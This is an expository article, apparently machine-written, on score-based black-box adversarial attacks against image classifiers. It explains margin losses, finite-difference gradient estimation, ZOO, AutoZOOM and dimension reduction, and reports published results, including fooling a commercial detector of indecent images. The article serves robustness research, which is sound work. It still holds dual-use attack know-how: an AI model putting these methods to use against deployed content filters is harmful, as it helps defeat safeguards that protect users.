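# Score-based black-box attacks on image classifiers

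## Attacking a classifier through its scores

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that the classifier gets it wrong. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng et al., 2021) opens with a photograph of a bagel that a network labels a piano after a change no viewer would see. In 2013, two research groups found how to compute such changes by gradient optimization, which requires access to the model's structure and weights.

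A score-based attack produces the same kind of image without access to the model's internals. The attacker sends the classifier an image, reads the score for each class, alters the image and sends it again. Each exchange is called a query. The method suits attacks on commercial services that keep their models private. Researchers also use it to test how robust a classifier is, and most published results come from such tests.

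### Images, scores and perturbation bounds

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image 299 pixels wide and 299 high has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, for a total of 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 numbers, each scaled to between 0 and 1. This is the input size of Inception-v3, the target network in many early attack papers. We write an image as a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers.

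The classifier is a function $f$ that takes an image $x$ and returns $K$ scores, $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, one for each class. It labels the image with the highest-scoring class. For ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most of the experiments, $K$ is 1,000. A network usually computes raw scores, called logits, then converts them to positive numbers that sum to 1 by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. Li and colleagues warn that papers often call scores probabilities when they are not. An attack only needs the scores to change when the image changes, whether or not they are probabilities.

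The change that the attacker makes is a second vector, $\delta$, added to the first. There are two common ways to measure its size:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_d^2}$$

The L-infinity size of a perturbation $\delta$ is the largest change it makes to any single value in the image, and its L2 size is its Euclidean length. For an image $x$ whose correct class is $y$, an adversarial example within the bound $\epsilon$ is an image $x + \delta$ that the classifier does not label $y$, where the size of $\delta$ is at most $\epsilon$ and every value of $x + \delta$ is between 0 and 1.

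These bounds permit quite different changes. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) follow common practice and test with an L-infinity bound of 0.05 and an L2 bound of 5. Under the L-infinity bound, each of the 268,203 values may change by up to 0.05, about 13 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Changing every value by 0.05 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 26. The L2 bound of 5 is much tighter for a change spread evenly over the whole picture, since it leaves less than 0.01 per value, but it lets the attacker change 25 values from zero to full brightness.

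Both bounds are rough stand-ins for "looks the same to a person". Some attacks set no bound and look for the smallest perturbation that works. They minimize the perturbation's squared length plus a penalty for failing to fool the classifier. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that this takes significantly more queries, so a query count for one kind of attack is a poor guide to the other.

### What the attacker can see

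Attacks differ in how much access to the classifier they need. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its training data, architecture and settings. In a decision-based, or label-only, attack, the attacker sees only the final label. A score-based attack falls between the two, because the weights stay hidden but the classifier returns the numerical scores it bases its decision on.

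Real services fall along this range, as *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) illustrates. At the time, Clarifai's detector of indecent images returned a probability for any picture. Google Cloud Vision returned scores for only a few top classes, and those scores did not sum to 1. Google Photos attached labels without scores.

An attacker who can see a classifier's scores needs far fewer queries than one who sees only its top label. Ilyas and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 at three levels of access, each time aiming for a randomly chosen wrong class within an L-infinity bound of 0.05. The median attack took 11,550 queries with all the scores, 49,624 with only the top class and its score, and 2.7 million with only the top label. At the price Clarifai then charged, 2.40 US dollars per thousand queries after the first 2,500,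 the median attack would cost about 22 dollars with all the scores and about 6,500 with only the top label. Part of this gap is due to the algorithms, because the label-only attack Ilyas and colleagues used had to build a substitute score by querying many randomly perturbed copies of each image, and label-only methods have improved since. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, put the current figures at dozens of queries for strong score-based attacks and thousands for label-only ones.

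Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, objected that real applications rarely expose their scores, which would somewhat limit the practical relevance of score-based attacks. The examples from Ilyas and colleagues show that this depends on the service. The objection is fair against a claim that score-based attacks threaten every deployed classifier, but it does not apply to testing, where a model's owner can read the scores.

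### The margin loss

The attacker needs one number that measures how close the classifier is to an error. The usual choice is the margin loss, the score of the true class minus the highest score among the others:

$$L(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x)$$

While the classifier is right, the margin is positive. Once it falls below zero, some other class has the top score and the attack has succeeded. That is the goal of an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong class. A targeted attack must produce one chosen class $t$, and its loss compares $t$ with its strongest rival:

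$$L_t(x) = \max_{k \neq t} f_k(x) - f_t(x)$$

In both cases the attack minimizes $L(x + \delta)$ over $\delta$, subject to the constraints that $\delta$ stays within $\epsilon$ and $x + \delta$ remains a valid image. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) adds a query budget, the limit that matters in practice. The attack succeeds only if it finds an image with a negative margin before the budget runs out. Dashtbani and colleagues point out that some attacks minimize other losses for the same purpose.

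In a made-up example, a classifier with three classes is given a picture of a cat. The attacker tries change A and change B separately on the original picture, uses the scores to choose A, and makes further changes to the result.

| Image sent | Cat | Dog | Fox | Label | Untargeted margin | Margin for target "fox" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | cat | 0.50 | 0.60 |
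| With change A | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.09 | cat | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| With change B | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.15 | cat | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| A and several more changes | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.08 | cat | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| One further change | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.07 | dog | −0.05 | 0.42 |

An attacker who sees only labels reads "cat" four times and learns nothing about which changes helped. The scores show at once that A was a step forward and B a step back, long before the label moves. (Label-only attacks get round this by starting at the other end. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues begins with a heavily distorted image that the classifier already gets wrong, and walks it back toward the original.)

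The last column shows that B was the better of the two changes for an attacker who wants "fox". The final image succeeds as an untargeted attack but is still 0.42 short for this attacker. Targeted attacks are harder and take more queries.

### From the exact gradient to a measured slope

An attacker who has the weights can attack this minimization with projected gradient descent, or PGD. The gradient $\nabla L(x)$ is a vector of $d$ slopes, one for each value in the image: the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Backpropagation, a pass backward through the network's layers, computes all $d$ of them together. PGD moves every value by a small fixed amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction lowers the loss, then brings any value that has strayed outside the bound back to its edge, and repeats. In symbols, with $\Pi$ for that last correction (the projection),

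$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x_t))\big)$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made PGD standard in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They raise the classifier's training loss instead of lowering the margin, so the minus sign becomes a plus, and they start from random points inside the bound. For each of five images, they ran PGD from 100,000 such points and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this and similar runs, they conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

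Without the weights there is no backpropagation, but the attacker can measure a slope. Take one value in the image, number $i$, raise it by a small amount $h$ and query the classifier, then lower it by $h$ and query again. With $e_i$ for the vector that has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, the finite difference is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

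For a smooth loss, the error shrinks with the square of $h$. But each slope takes two queries, so one full gradient for Inception-v3 takes 536,406. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) set out to make this number manageable in *ZOO*.

The attacker can instead move all the values at once, along some direction $u$, and measure the slope in that direction:

$$\frac{L(x + \mu u) - L(x)}{\mu} \approx \nabla L(x) \cdot u$$

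The directional derivative is the slope of the margin along a direction $u$. Suppose the margin of the cat picture drops from 0.500 to 0.497 after a step of $\mu = 0.01$ along $u$. The slope is then −0.3, so moving further along $u$ should lower the margin more. If the margin had risen, the attacker would move in the opposite direction.

One such measurement is a single number, where the gradient has $d$ of them. To get a vector, the attacker multiplies the slope by $u$ itself and averages over $m$ random directions:

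$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{L(x + \mu u_j) - L(x)}{\mu}\, u_j$$

When $\mu$ is small, each term in the average is close to $(\nabla L \cdot u)\,u$. Entry $i$ of that vector is the sum of every slope in the gradient multiplied by $u_i$ and by the matching entry of $u$. If the entries of $u$ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the product of two different entries averages 0, and the square of one entry averages 1. Entry $i$ therefore averages to approximately slope $i$, so the average estimates the gradient. Random-direction attacks such as natural evolution strategies rely on this.

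The estimate is very noisy, however. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) show in *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* that the squared error of a one-direction estimate grows in proportion to $d$, and that averaging over $m$ directions divides this error by $m$. With 50 directions and 268,203 dimensions, the error is far larger than the gradient. The attacker can't fix this by shrinking $\mu$, which reduces only the error caused by the curvature of the loss. If $\mu$ is too small, any noise in the system hides the difference between the two scores. The attack can still work because it only needs a step that lowers the loss, and a rough estimate often supplies one.

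### Estimating a gradient or keeping what helps

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) divides score-based attacks into two families. One family, gradient-estimation attacks, replaces the true gradient with the estimate $\hat{g}$ and runs PGD as before. Each update to the image requires a whole block of queries, so an attack that is limited to 10,000 queries and uses 50 for each estimate gets 200 steps.

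Random-search attacks skip the estimate. They propose a change, query once, keep the change if the loss fell and discard it if not:

$$x_{t+1} = \begin{cases} x_t + \mu u & \text{if } L(x_t + \mu u) < L(x_t) \\ x_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

after which the attacker projects the result back inside the bound. Both families look at the same quantity, the difference between two losses. Gradient estimation uses its size, to weight each direction in the average. Random search uses only its sign, so it throws information away, but every query is a chance to move. Its success depends heavily on what it proposes. A change drawn blindly from all possible directions will rarely do much, and the better attacks of this kind owe their efficiency to a good choice of candidates.

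The line between gradient-approximating and search methods is blurry. SignHunter, a 2020 attack, looks for the sign of each slope and ignores its size. Li and colleagues list it among the gradient-approximating methods, while Javeri and colleagues count it as search. The label matters little to the attacker. The practical difference is how many queries an attack makes before it changes the image, and how much each change achieves.

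### How papers count the cost

Published comparisons use four measures. The query budget is the maximum number of queries the attacker may make for one image. The success rate is the share of attacked images for which the attack finds an adversarial example within both the budget and the perturbation bound, and the failure rate is the remaining share. Mean queries is the average number of queries per image, and median queries is the number that half of the images fall below.

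According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, the usual test by 2019 used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and allowed 10,000 queries for each. They attack only the photographs that the classifier initially gets right, and they compute the mean and median number of queries over successful attacks only.

In another invented example, an attack is run on six images. It succeeds on five, after 40, 60, 100, 200 and 4,600 queries, and fails on the sixth after reaching its limit of 10,000. The success rate is 83%, the median is 100 queries and the mean is 1,000. The image that took 4,600 queries accounts for almost all of that mean, which is why papers report both the median and the mean. Neither includes the failed run, which used the most queries, so an attack that fails on hard images can appear to need fewer queries than one that succeeds on them.

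The query budget also affects the other reported numbers, such as the success rate. Ilyas and colleagues allowed their full-score attack up to a million queries per image and reported 99.2% success. Since the median was 11,550 queries, the same attack with a budget of 10,000 would have failed on about half of the images or more.

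## ZOO and pixel-by-pixel gradient estimation

ZOO, short for zeroth order optimization, adapts a white-box attack to run on scores alone. Chen and colleagues started from one of the strongest attacks then known, which Carlini and Wagner had published in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), and replaced the two parts that need the network's internals. ZOO computes a similar loss from the scores instead of the logits and estimates its gradient with queries instead of backpropagation. According to *Prior Convictions* (2018), Chen and colleagues were the first to use finite differences in this basic form for a black-box attack.

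### The logarithm in the loss

The Carlini–Wagner attack sets no perturbation bound. It minimizes

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x + \delta)$$

The constant $c$ weights $\ell$, the penalty for failure, which is the margin loss on logits with a floor at zero. Once the classifier errs the penalty vanishes, and the attack spends its remaining steps shrinking the perturbation. ZOO puts the logarithm of each score where the logit was. For a target class $t$,

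$$\ell_t(x) = \max\Big\{\max_{k \neq t} \log f_k(x) - \log f_t(x),\; 0\Big\}$$

and for an untargeted attack the difference runs from the true class to its strongest rival.

The logarithm matters because a trained network tends to give almost all of the score to one class. Inception-v3 scores one photograph from the ZOO experiments as "bagel" at 97.0% and "grand piano" at 0.0006%. If a small change to the picture doubled the "grand piano" score, the ordinary margin would barely change, from 0.969994 to 0.969988, while the log margin would drop from 12.0 to 11.3.

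When a network converts its logits to scores with softmax, the logarithm of each score is the logit minus a constant that is the same for every class. Bhagoji, He and colleagues point out in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms* that this constant cancels when the attacker subtracts one log score from another. ZOO's penalty is therefore identical to Carlini and Wagner's against such a network, and hiding the logits gives no protection.

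Carlini and Wagner had already found that attacks using probabilities instead of logits often fail, even with true gradients. On MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, their penalty on logits succeeded every time, while the same penalty on probabilities succeeded 44% of the time for an average target class and 18% for the hardest. They found that the target's logit rises almost in a straight line between the original image and the adversarial one, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. For one loss that used probabilities, the average slope near the original image was about one millionth.

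A flat loss is an even bigger problem for an attacker who has to measure slopes. ZOO compares two images that differ by 0.0002 in one value, so a slope of one millionth changes the loss by $2 \times 10^{-10}$. A 32-bit number just below 1 cannot represent a change smaller than about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. Bhagoji and colleagues saw the effect in their own finite-difference attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attack fooled the network on every image when it used log scores, but on 62% when it used the true class's probability. The second loss also ignores the runner-up class, so the logarithm may not account for the whole gap. In 2026, Javeri and colleagues described the log margin as still widely used in score-based attacks.

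### Slope and curvature, one value at a time

For each value in the image that it visits, ZOO measures the slope by the symmetric difference of the previous section, with $h = 0.0001$. Chen and colleagues argue that the estimate need not be very accurate, since some white-box attacks succeed with only the sign of each slope. One more query, at the unmodified image, gives the second derivative as well:

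$$\hat{h}_i = \frac{L(x + h e_i) - 2L(x) + L(x - h e_i)}{h^2}$$

where $L$ now stands for the whole quantity the attack is minimizing. The extra query serves every value in the image, so the curvature comes almost free.

In an example with invented numbers and a larger step, $h = 0.01$, the loss is 2.000 at the current image, 1.996 with value $i$ raised by $h$ and 2.006 with it lowered by $h$. The slope is $(1.996 - 2.006)/0.02 = -0.5$ and the curvature is $(1.996 - 4.000 + 2.006)/0.0001 = 20$. Newton's method treats the loss as a parabola and moves to its lowest point, here by raising value $i$ by $0.5/20 = 0.025$. If the curvature is zero or negative, there is no lowest point, and ZOO takes an ordinary step down the slope.

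The version that worked better skips the curvature and uses ADAM, a standard rule for training networks. ADAM keeps two running averages for each value, one of its slopes and one of their squares:

$$m_i \leftarrow 0.9\, m_i + 0.1\, \hat{g}_i \qquad\qquad v_i \leftarrow 0.999\, v_i + 0.001\, \hat{g}_i^2$$

It corrects both averages for having started at zero, then moves the value by $-\eta\, m_i / \sqrt{v_i}$, where $\eta$ is the step size. On a first visit, the corrected averages are $\hat{g}_i$ and $\hat{g}_i^2$, so the value moves by exactly $\eta$ regardless of how steep the slope is. Later steps shrink if the measured slopes keep changing sign.

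In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the ADAM version produced perturbations with a mean L2 size of 0.399, compared with 0.542 for Newton's method. Rounding error probably explains part of the difference. An error of $10^{-7}$ in the loss shifts the slope estimate by about 0.0005, but it shifts the curvature estimate by about 10 because the curvature formula divides by $h^2 = 10^{-8}$. However, Chen and colleagues say in the notes to their code that the Newton version is more stable near the optimum.

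### Why ZOO never computes a whole gradient

Estimating a full gradient for Inception-v3 takes 536,406 queries. According to Chen and colleagues, one evaluation of the network takes tens of milliseconds on a single graphics card. Even at 10 milliseconds per query, running the queries sequentially would take about an hour and a half for a single gradient step, and a targeted attack can need hundreds of steps. At Clarifai's 2018 price, one step would have cost about 1,280 dollars.

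ZOO uses coordinate descent instead. It picks 128 values at random, uses 256 queries to estimate their slopes, updates those 128 values, and picks again. This batch size suits a graphics card, which evaluates many images in parallel. Estimating one full gradient takes as many queries as about 2,095 of these updates.

Visiting every pixel value once still takes as many queries as estimating a full gradient. Working in batches helps because each batch starts from an image that earlier batches have improved, and because the attacker can choose which values to visit. Most of ZOO's query savings come from choosing these values well.

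### A smaller picture, enlarged in stages

The first economy is to search for a small perturbation image and stretch it. ZOO adjusts a grid of 32 × 32 × 3 values, enlarges it to 299 × 299 by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the new pixels by blending their neighbours, and adds the result to the photograph. The photograph keeps its full resolution. The search space shrinks from 268,203 dimensions to 3,072, and a complete pass takes 6,144 queries. In exchange the attack gives up fine detail, because each grid value now controls a patch of the picture about nine pixels across. Some images have no adversarial example that such a coarse pattern can reach, or none that the attack finds. (AutoZOOM later replaced the stretching with a learned transformation.)

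A larger grid can represent more perturbations but takes longer to search, so ZOO's second way to save queries is to start with a small grid and enlarge it. When the loss stops falling noticeably, ZOO resizes the current grid to 64 × 64 × 3, and later to 128 × 128 × 3. Each enlargement preserves the coarse pattern, so the attack only has to refine it. A full pass takes 24,576 queries on the middle grid and 98,304 on the largest.

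On the larger grids, ZOO also stops sampling values evenly. It divides the picture into 8 × 8 regions, finds the largest change it has made so far in each, and samples values in proportion to those changes, updating the proportions as the attack continues. Chen and colleagues reason that pixels near the main object matter more than those in the corners, and that the perturbation shows where the object is. On the smallest grid they sample evenly so that the attack explores the whole picture first. One risk is that ZOO will rarely return to a region that the first stage left alone, even if fine changes there would have helped.

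### ZOO beside the white-box original

Chen and colleagues ran ZOO and the Carlini–Wagner attack on the same networks. On each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, they made 200 untargeted attacks and 900 targeted ones, with each of 100 images targeted at all nine wrong classes. These images are small enough that ZOO searched them at full size, without any of the three computation-saving techniques. For ImageNet, they used 150 photographs that Inception-v3 classified correctly.

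| Images and goal | Success, Carlini–Wagner | Success, ZOO | Mean L2, Carlini–Wagner | Mean L2, ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 100% | 100% | 1.481 | 1.496 |
| MNIST, targeted | 100% | 98.9% | 2.007 | 1.987 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 100% | 100% | 0.180 | 0.200 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 100% | 96.8% | 0.380 | 0.399 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 100% | 88.9% | 0.373 | 1.199 |

On the small images, the attack did almost as well without access to the weights. The main alternative at the time did far worse. In that approach, an attacker trained a surrogate model to imitate the target, attacked the surrogate using its exact gradient, and hoped the target would make the same mistake. Chen and colleagues' best targeted success rates with this method were 26.7% on MNIST and 11.5% on CIFAR-10, and they judged it impractical to train a surrogate for Inception-v3.

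The ImageNet row looks weaker partly because the ZOO paper limited each attack to 1,500 iterations on the 32 × 32 × 3 grid. That is 384,000 queries, fewer than it would take to estimate one gradient over every pixel of the full-size image. The paper also fixed $c$ at 10, whereas for the small images it searched for the best value over as many as nine runs. The mean perturbation had an L2 norm of 1.199, about three times that of Carlini and Wagner's attack but well below the bound of 5 used in later tests.

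Chen and colleagues reported ZOO's running time in minutes rather than its number of queries, and later query counts for small images vary widely. In their supplement, Bhagoji and colleagues give 770,000 queries for an MNIST image, which matches a complete run of 3,000 iterations at 256 queries each. In *AutoZOOM*, Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018) stopped counting at the first success and ran ZOO on a reduced grid. Their means for targeted attacks on MNIST were between 13,000 and 36,000 queries, depending on the starting value of $c$. Even counted this way, ZOO needed far more queries on ImageNet. In their test of 50 targeted attacks on Inception-v3, ZOO succeeded on 76%, and its first success took 2.2 million queries on average.

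### From bagel to grand piano

Chen and colleagues chose the bagel photograph to demonstrate a hard targeted attack because ZOO, using a 32 × 32 × 3 grid, had failed to make Inception-v3 classify it as anything but a bagel. They set the target to "grand piano", to which the network assigned a probability of 0.0006%, and allowed ZOO 20,000 iterations with all three techniques for reducing computation. They enlarged the grid to 64 × 64 × 3 at iteration 2,000 and to 128 × 128 × 3 at iteration 10,000.

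The attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227. Each iteration used two queries for each of 128 values, so reaching this point took about 3.9 million queries, roughly as many as seven full gradient estimates would require. The whole run took about 260 minutes, and the final perturbation had an L2 norm of 3.425.

In the final image, the probability of "bagel" had fallen to about 0.6% and that of "grand piano" had risen just above it, which was enough to make "grand piano" the top class. Since no class scored higher, the remaining 99% must have been spread over more than 150 other classes. The target's probability was so low because the loss reaches zero as soon as the target draws level with the highest-scoring other class, so the attack has no incentive to raise it further. A service that ignores low-confidence labels would not have accepted the "grand piano" label.

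Chen and colleagues repeated the run with one part of the method removed each time to see which parts mattered. One of these parts resets ADAM's running averages when the attack first succeeds. Without the reset, the averages still hold slopes from before the success, so ADAM keeps pushing the image toward "piano" when the only task left is to shrink the perturbation.

| Version of the attack | First success (iteration) | Final L2 size | Final loss |
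|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 15,227 | 3.425 | 11.735 |
| Without staged enlargement | none in 20,000 | – | 62.439 |
| Without importance sampling | 17,403 | 3.635 | 13.216 |
| Without the ADAM reset | 15,227 | 3.479 | 12.111 |

Staged enlargement mattered most, since without it the loss fell very slowly, which Chen and colleagues attributed to the size of the search space. The small grid alone had already failed on this image, so neither size was enough by itself. Importance sampling saved 2,176 iterations, or about 557,000 queries, and the reset only made the perturbation slightly smaller. These results come from one run per version on a single photograph that Chen and colleagues chose for its difficulty, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the sizes of the effects.

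### Where pixel-by-pixel estimation is affordable

On small images, an attacker can estimate the whole gradient. An MNIST image has 784 values, so each estimate takes 1,568 queries, two per value. Bhagoji and colleagues took 40 steps this way, using 62,720 queries, and fooled their network on every image within an L-infinity bound of 0.3. They then changed random groups of eight values together and measured one slope per group, which reduced the total to about 8,000 queries with 98.4% success. Grouping lowered the success rate of targeted attacks more, from 99.7% to 73.8%.

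The grouped version also succeeded against Clarifai's detector of indecent images on 20 of 21 pictures, with an average of 228 queries. It started with groups of 10,000 values and measured slopes with a step of one intensity level on the 0 to 255 scale. ZOO's step of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of a level. With a step that small, a service that accepts ordinary 8-bit image files would almost always receive the same picture twice, so the measured slope would be zero.

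The classifier can cause the same failure. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, ran a simplified ZOO against XGBoost, a classifier that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, on a table of features for spotting phishing links. A tree's output changes only when a feature crosses one of its thresholds, so a small change to a feature usually has no effect. Averaged over perturbation sizes, the classifier's accuracy was 0.980 under this attack and 0.981 with no attack. Square Attack, which needs no slopes, reduced it to 0.362. ZOO had about 980 queries for each perturbation size and Square Attack had 150, so a shortage of queries does not explain the difference. Giving ZOO more steps did not help either.

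Where gradients exist, estimating them one coordinate at a time can use queries efficiently. *DeepZero* (2023), which trains neural networks without backpropagation, finds coordinate-wise estimates more accurate than random-direction ones at an equal number of queries. However, a complete coordinate-wise estimate needs a number of queries proportional to the dimension, and an attacker can often make progress with a much less accurate estimate. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2026) states that natural evolution strategies, which use random directions, need two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than pixel-wise differences. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026) also uses random directions for full-resolution document scans, ruling out the coordinate-wise method as too resource-intensive.

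## AutoZOOM and searching in fewer dimensions

ZOO adjusts a coarse grid of values and stretches it to the size of the photograph. This stretching is a simple decoder, a fixed function $D$ that turns a short vector $\delta'$ of $d'$ numbers into a full-size perturbation. The attacker sends the classifier $x + D(\delta')$ and changes only $\delta'$. AutoZOOM, which Tu and colleagues built from ZOO, keeps ZOO's loss but measures slopes along random directions instead of one value at a time, and it offers a choice of two decoders.

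### Two queries per step

AutoZOOM estimates the gradient of $L$, the whole quantity it minimizes, with respect to the short vector. It measures the slope along each of $q$ random directions of length 1, multiplies each slope by its direction, averages the results and multiplies the average by a scaling factor $b$. Each estimate takes $q + 1$ queries, one at the current image and one for each direction.

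Tu and colleagues used an error bound to choose $b$ and $q$. Leaving aside an error that comes from the curvature of the loss, and writing $s$ for $b/d$, the expected squared error in $d$ dimensions is at most

$$4\left[(1-s)^2 + s^2\left(1 + \frac{d}{q}\right)\right]\|\nabla L\|_2^2$$

The best $b$ is $dq/(2q+d)$, which is close to $q$ when $q$ is much smaller than $d$, so they set $b = q$. The expression in square brackets is then close to 1 for any small $q$. On a 32 × 32 × 3 grid with a single direction it is 0.9997, and a few more directions hardly lower it. They therefore argue for using one direction.

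The bound is too weak to explain why the attack works. An attacker who guessed that every slope was zero would have a squared error of $\|\nabla L\|_2^2$, about a quarter of what the bound allows. A better explanation is that a single direction $u$ gives an estimate close to $u$ multiplied by the slope along $u$, so a small step against the estimate lowers the loss unless that slope is zero. AutoZOOM also feeds its estimates to ADAM, whose running average blends roughly the last ten and so does some of the averaging that a larger $q$ would do.

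Until the attack first succeeds, AutoZOOM uses one direction and makes two queries per step, compared with ZOO's 256. After that, it only has to shrink the perturbation. More accurate slopes help with this, so AutoZOOM can raise $q$, the number of directions. In the ImageNet tests, this reduced the final distortion, but the gain levelled off at $q = 4$, or five queries per step. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, using one direction throughout gave perturbations about as small as ZOO's.

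AutoZOOM also adjusts $c$, the weight on the penalty for failure in ZOO's loss. At regular intervals it multiplies $c$ by 10 if the attack has not yet succeeded, and halves it otherwise. The starting value of $c$ strongly affects the query counts.

### A trained decoder and a plain one

The simpler decoder is bilinear resizing, as in ZOO. The other comes from an autoencoder, which pairs an encoder network that compresses an image into a short code with a decoder network that rebuilds the image from the code. The attacker trains the autoencoder once, without querying the classifier, then discards the encoder and uses the decoder to produce perturbations.

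Tu and colleagues chose an autoencoder because successful perturbations often contain a faint pattern resembling the target class. A network trained to generate natural images might produce such patterns more easily than a resizer. Their short vectors had 196 numbers for MNIST (25% of the full image), 192 for CIFAR-10 (6.25%) and 3,072 for ImageNet (1.15%).

The ImageNet autoencoder was trained on about 9,000 images from the same ten classes that supplied both the attacked photographs and the target labels. An attacker who didn't know the classes in advance would have to train on a broader collection, and might get a less useful decoder.

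### Where the 93% comes from

Tu and colleagues state in their abstract that AutoZOOM reduces ZOO's mean query count by at least 93% on all three datasets. They ran 450 targeted attacks on MNIST, 450 on CIFAR-10, and 50 on ImageNet photographs with Inception-v3 as the classifier. The table gives the mean number of queries to the first success, with a starting weight of 10.

| Attack | Decoder | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
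|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Resizing | 13,325 | 10,015 | 2,226,405 |
| ZOO | Autoencoder | 12,102 | 4,893 | 1,588,920 |
| AutoZOOM | Resizing | 612 | 624 | 14,229 |
| AutoZOOM | Autoencoder | 510 | 259 | 13,525 |

All four versions search the same number of dimensions, so comparing the two rows that use resizing isolates the effect of changing the estimator. That change cut the query count by a factor of 22 on MNIST, 16 on CIFAR-10 and 156 on ImageNet. Replacing AutoZOOM's resizer with the autoencoder cut it by another 17%, 58% and 5%, respectively. The ImageNet reduction could easily be chance, since it comes from only 50 attacks. Tu and colleagues recommend resizing for robustness tests because it needs no training.

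Part of the gap attributed to the estimator may reflect how fast the grid changes rather than how good the slope estimates are. Both attacks started with the same step size, but for every 256 queries, ZOO changes 128 of the 3,072 grid values once, while AutoZOOM takes 128 steps that each change all of them.

The 93% figure comes from the least favourable setting, a starting weight of 0.1, where AutoZOOM with the autoencoder needed 2,428 queries on MNIST and ZOO needed 35,738. At the same weight, AutoZOOM with resizing reduced queries on CIFAR-10 by 92%. The abstract also gives 93% as the reduction in queries needed to reach a given distortion, which slightly overstates the MNIST reductions of 92% at a starting weight of 0.1 and 88% when both attacks started at 10.

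On ImageNet, AutoZOOM's first successful adversarial images had about three times ZOO's mean distortion per pixel. But ZOO succeeded on only 76% of the photographs, while AutoZOOM succeeded on all of them, so ZOO's averages leave out the images that were hardest for it to attack. Untargeted attacks on the same photographs needed far fewer queries for both methods, with averages of 1,695 for AutoZOOM with resizing and 271,628 for ZOO.

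ZOO already searched fewer dimensions, so these comparisons don't measure the benefit of doing so. To measure it, Tu and colleagues also ran AutoZOOM on the full-size images. Reducing the dimension cut the number of queries by 35–40% on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They reported a reduction of at least 95% on ImageNet, but the full-size attack didn't succeed within 200,000 queries, so the number it needs is unknown. The random-direction estimator let AutoZOOM use far fewer queries than ZOO, but on large images AutoZOOM also needed the small search space.

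### Grouping pixels and using principal components

Bhagoji and colleagues measured fewer slopes without training a decoder. They split the pixel values into random groups of eight, measured one average slope for each group, and assigned it to all eight values.

This loses information when the slopes in a group differ. For example, if a group has four values with slopes 0.5, 0.4, −0.3 and −0.2, the average is 0.1, so the attacker lowers all four, and two of them move the wrong way. If each moves by 0.01, the loss falls by 0.004. Moving each value in its best direction would lower the loss by 0.014, so the attacker gets 29% of the possible reduction using a quarter of the queries.

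This should be less of a problem for groups of neighbouring pixels, since neighbours tend to have similar slopes. *DeepSearch* (2019) therefore starts with square blocks and changes all the pixels in a block in the same direction. The bandit attack uses square tiles for a similar reason.

Bhagoji and colleagues' other method uses principal components, the patterns along which a collection of images varies most. The first component captures as much of the variation as one pattern can, the second as much as possible of what remains, and so on. The attacker computes these from a set of images, measures the slope $\alpha_i$ along each of the top $k$ components $v_i$, and adds them up:

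$$\hat{g} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i v_i$$

This takes $2k$ queries, but Bhagoji and colleagues note that the attacker needs images representative of the classifier's training data. They used 100 components for MNIST and 400 for CIFAR-10, so that a complete attack took about 8,000 queries with either method.

The better method depended on the dataset. In targeted attacks on MNIST, principal components succeeded 96.2% of the time and random grouping 73.8%. On CIFAR-10, random grouping succeeded 97.0% of the time and principal components 81.0%, and the perturbations from principal components were nearly twice as large. The ordering was the same for a second network on each dataset.

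One likely reason is that the components describe how images vary, which need not match what the classifier is sensitive to. The attacker uses the same 400 patterns at every step and so never measures any part of the gradient that lies outside them. Random grouping draws new groups each time, so a detail that one grouping blurs may show up in the next. *QEBA* (2020), a label-only attack, addresses the mismatch by computing principal components from gradients instead of images, using reference models to which the attacker has full access.

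### What a smaller space can leave out

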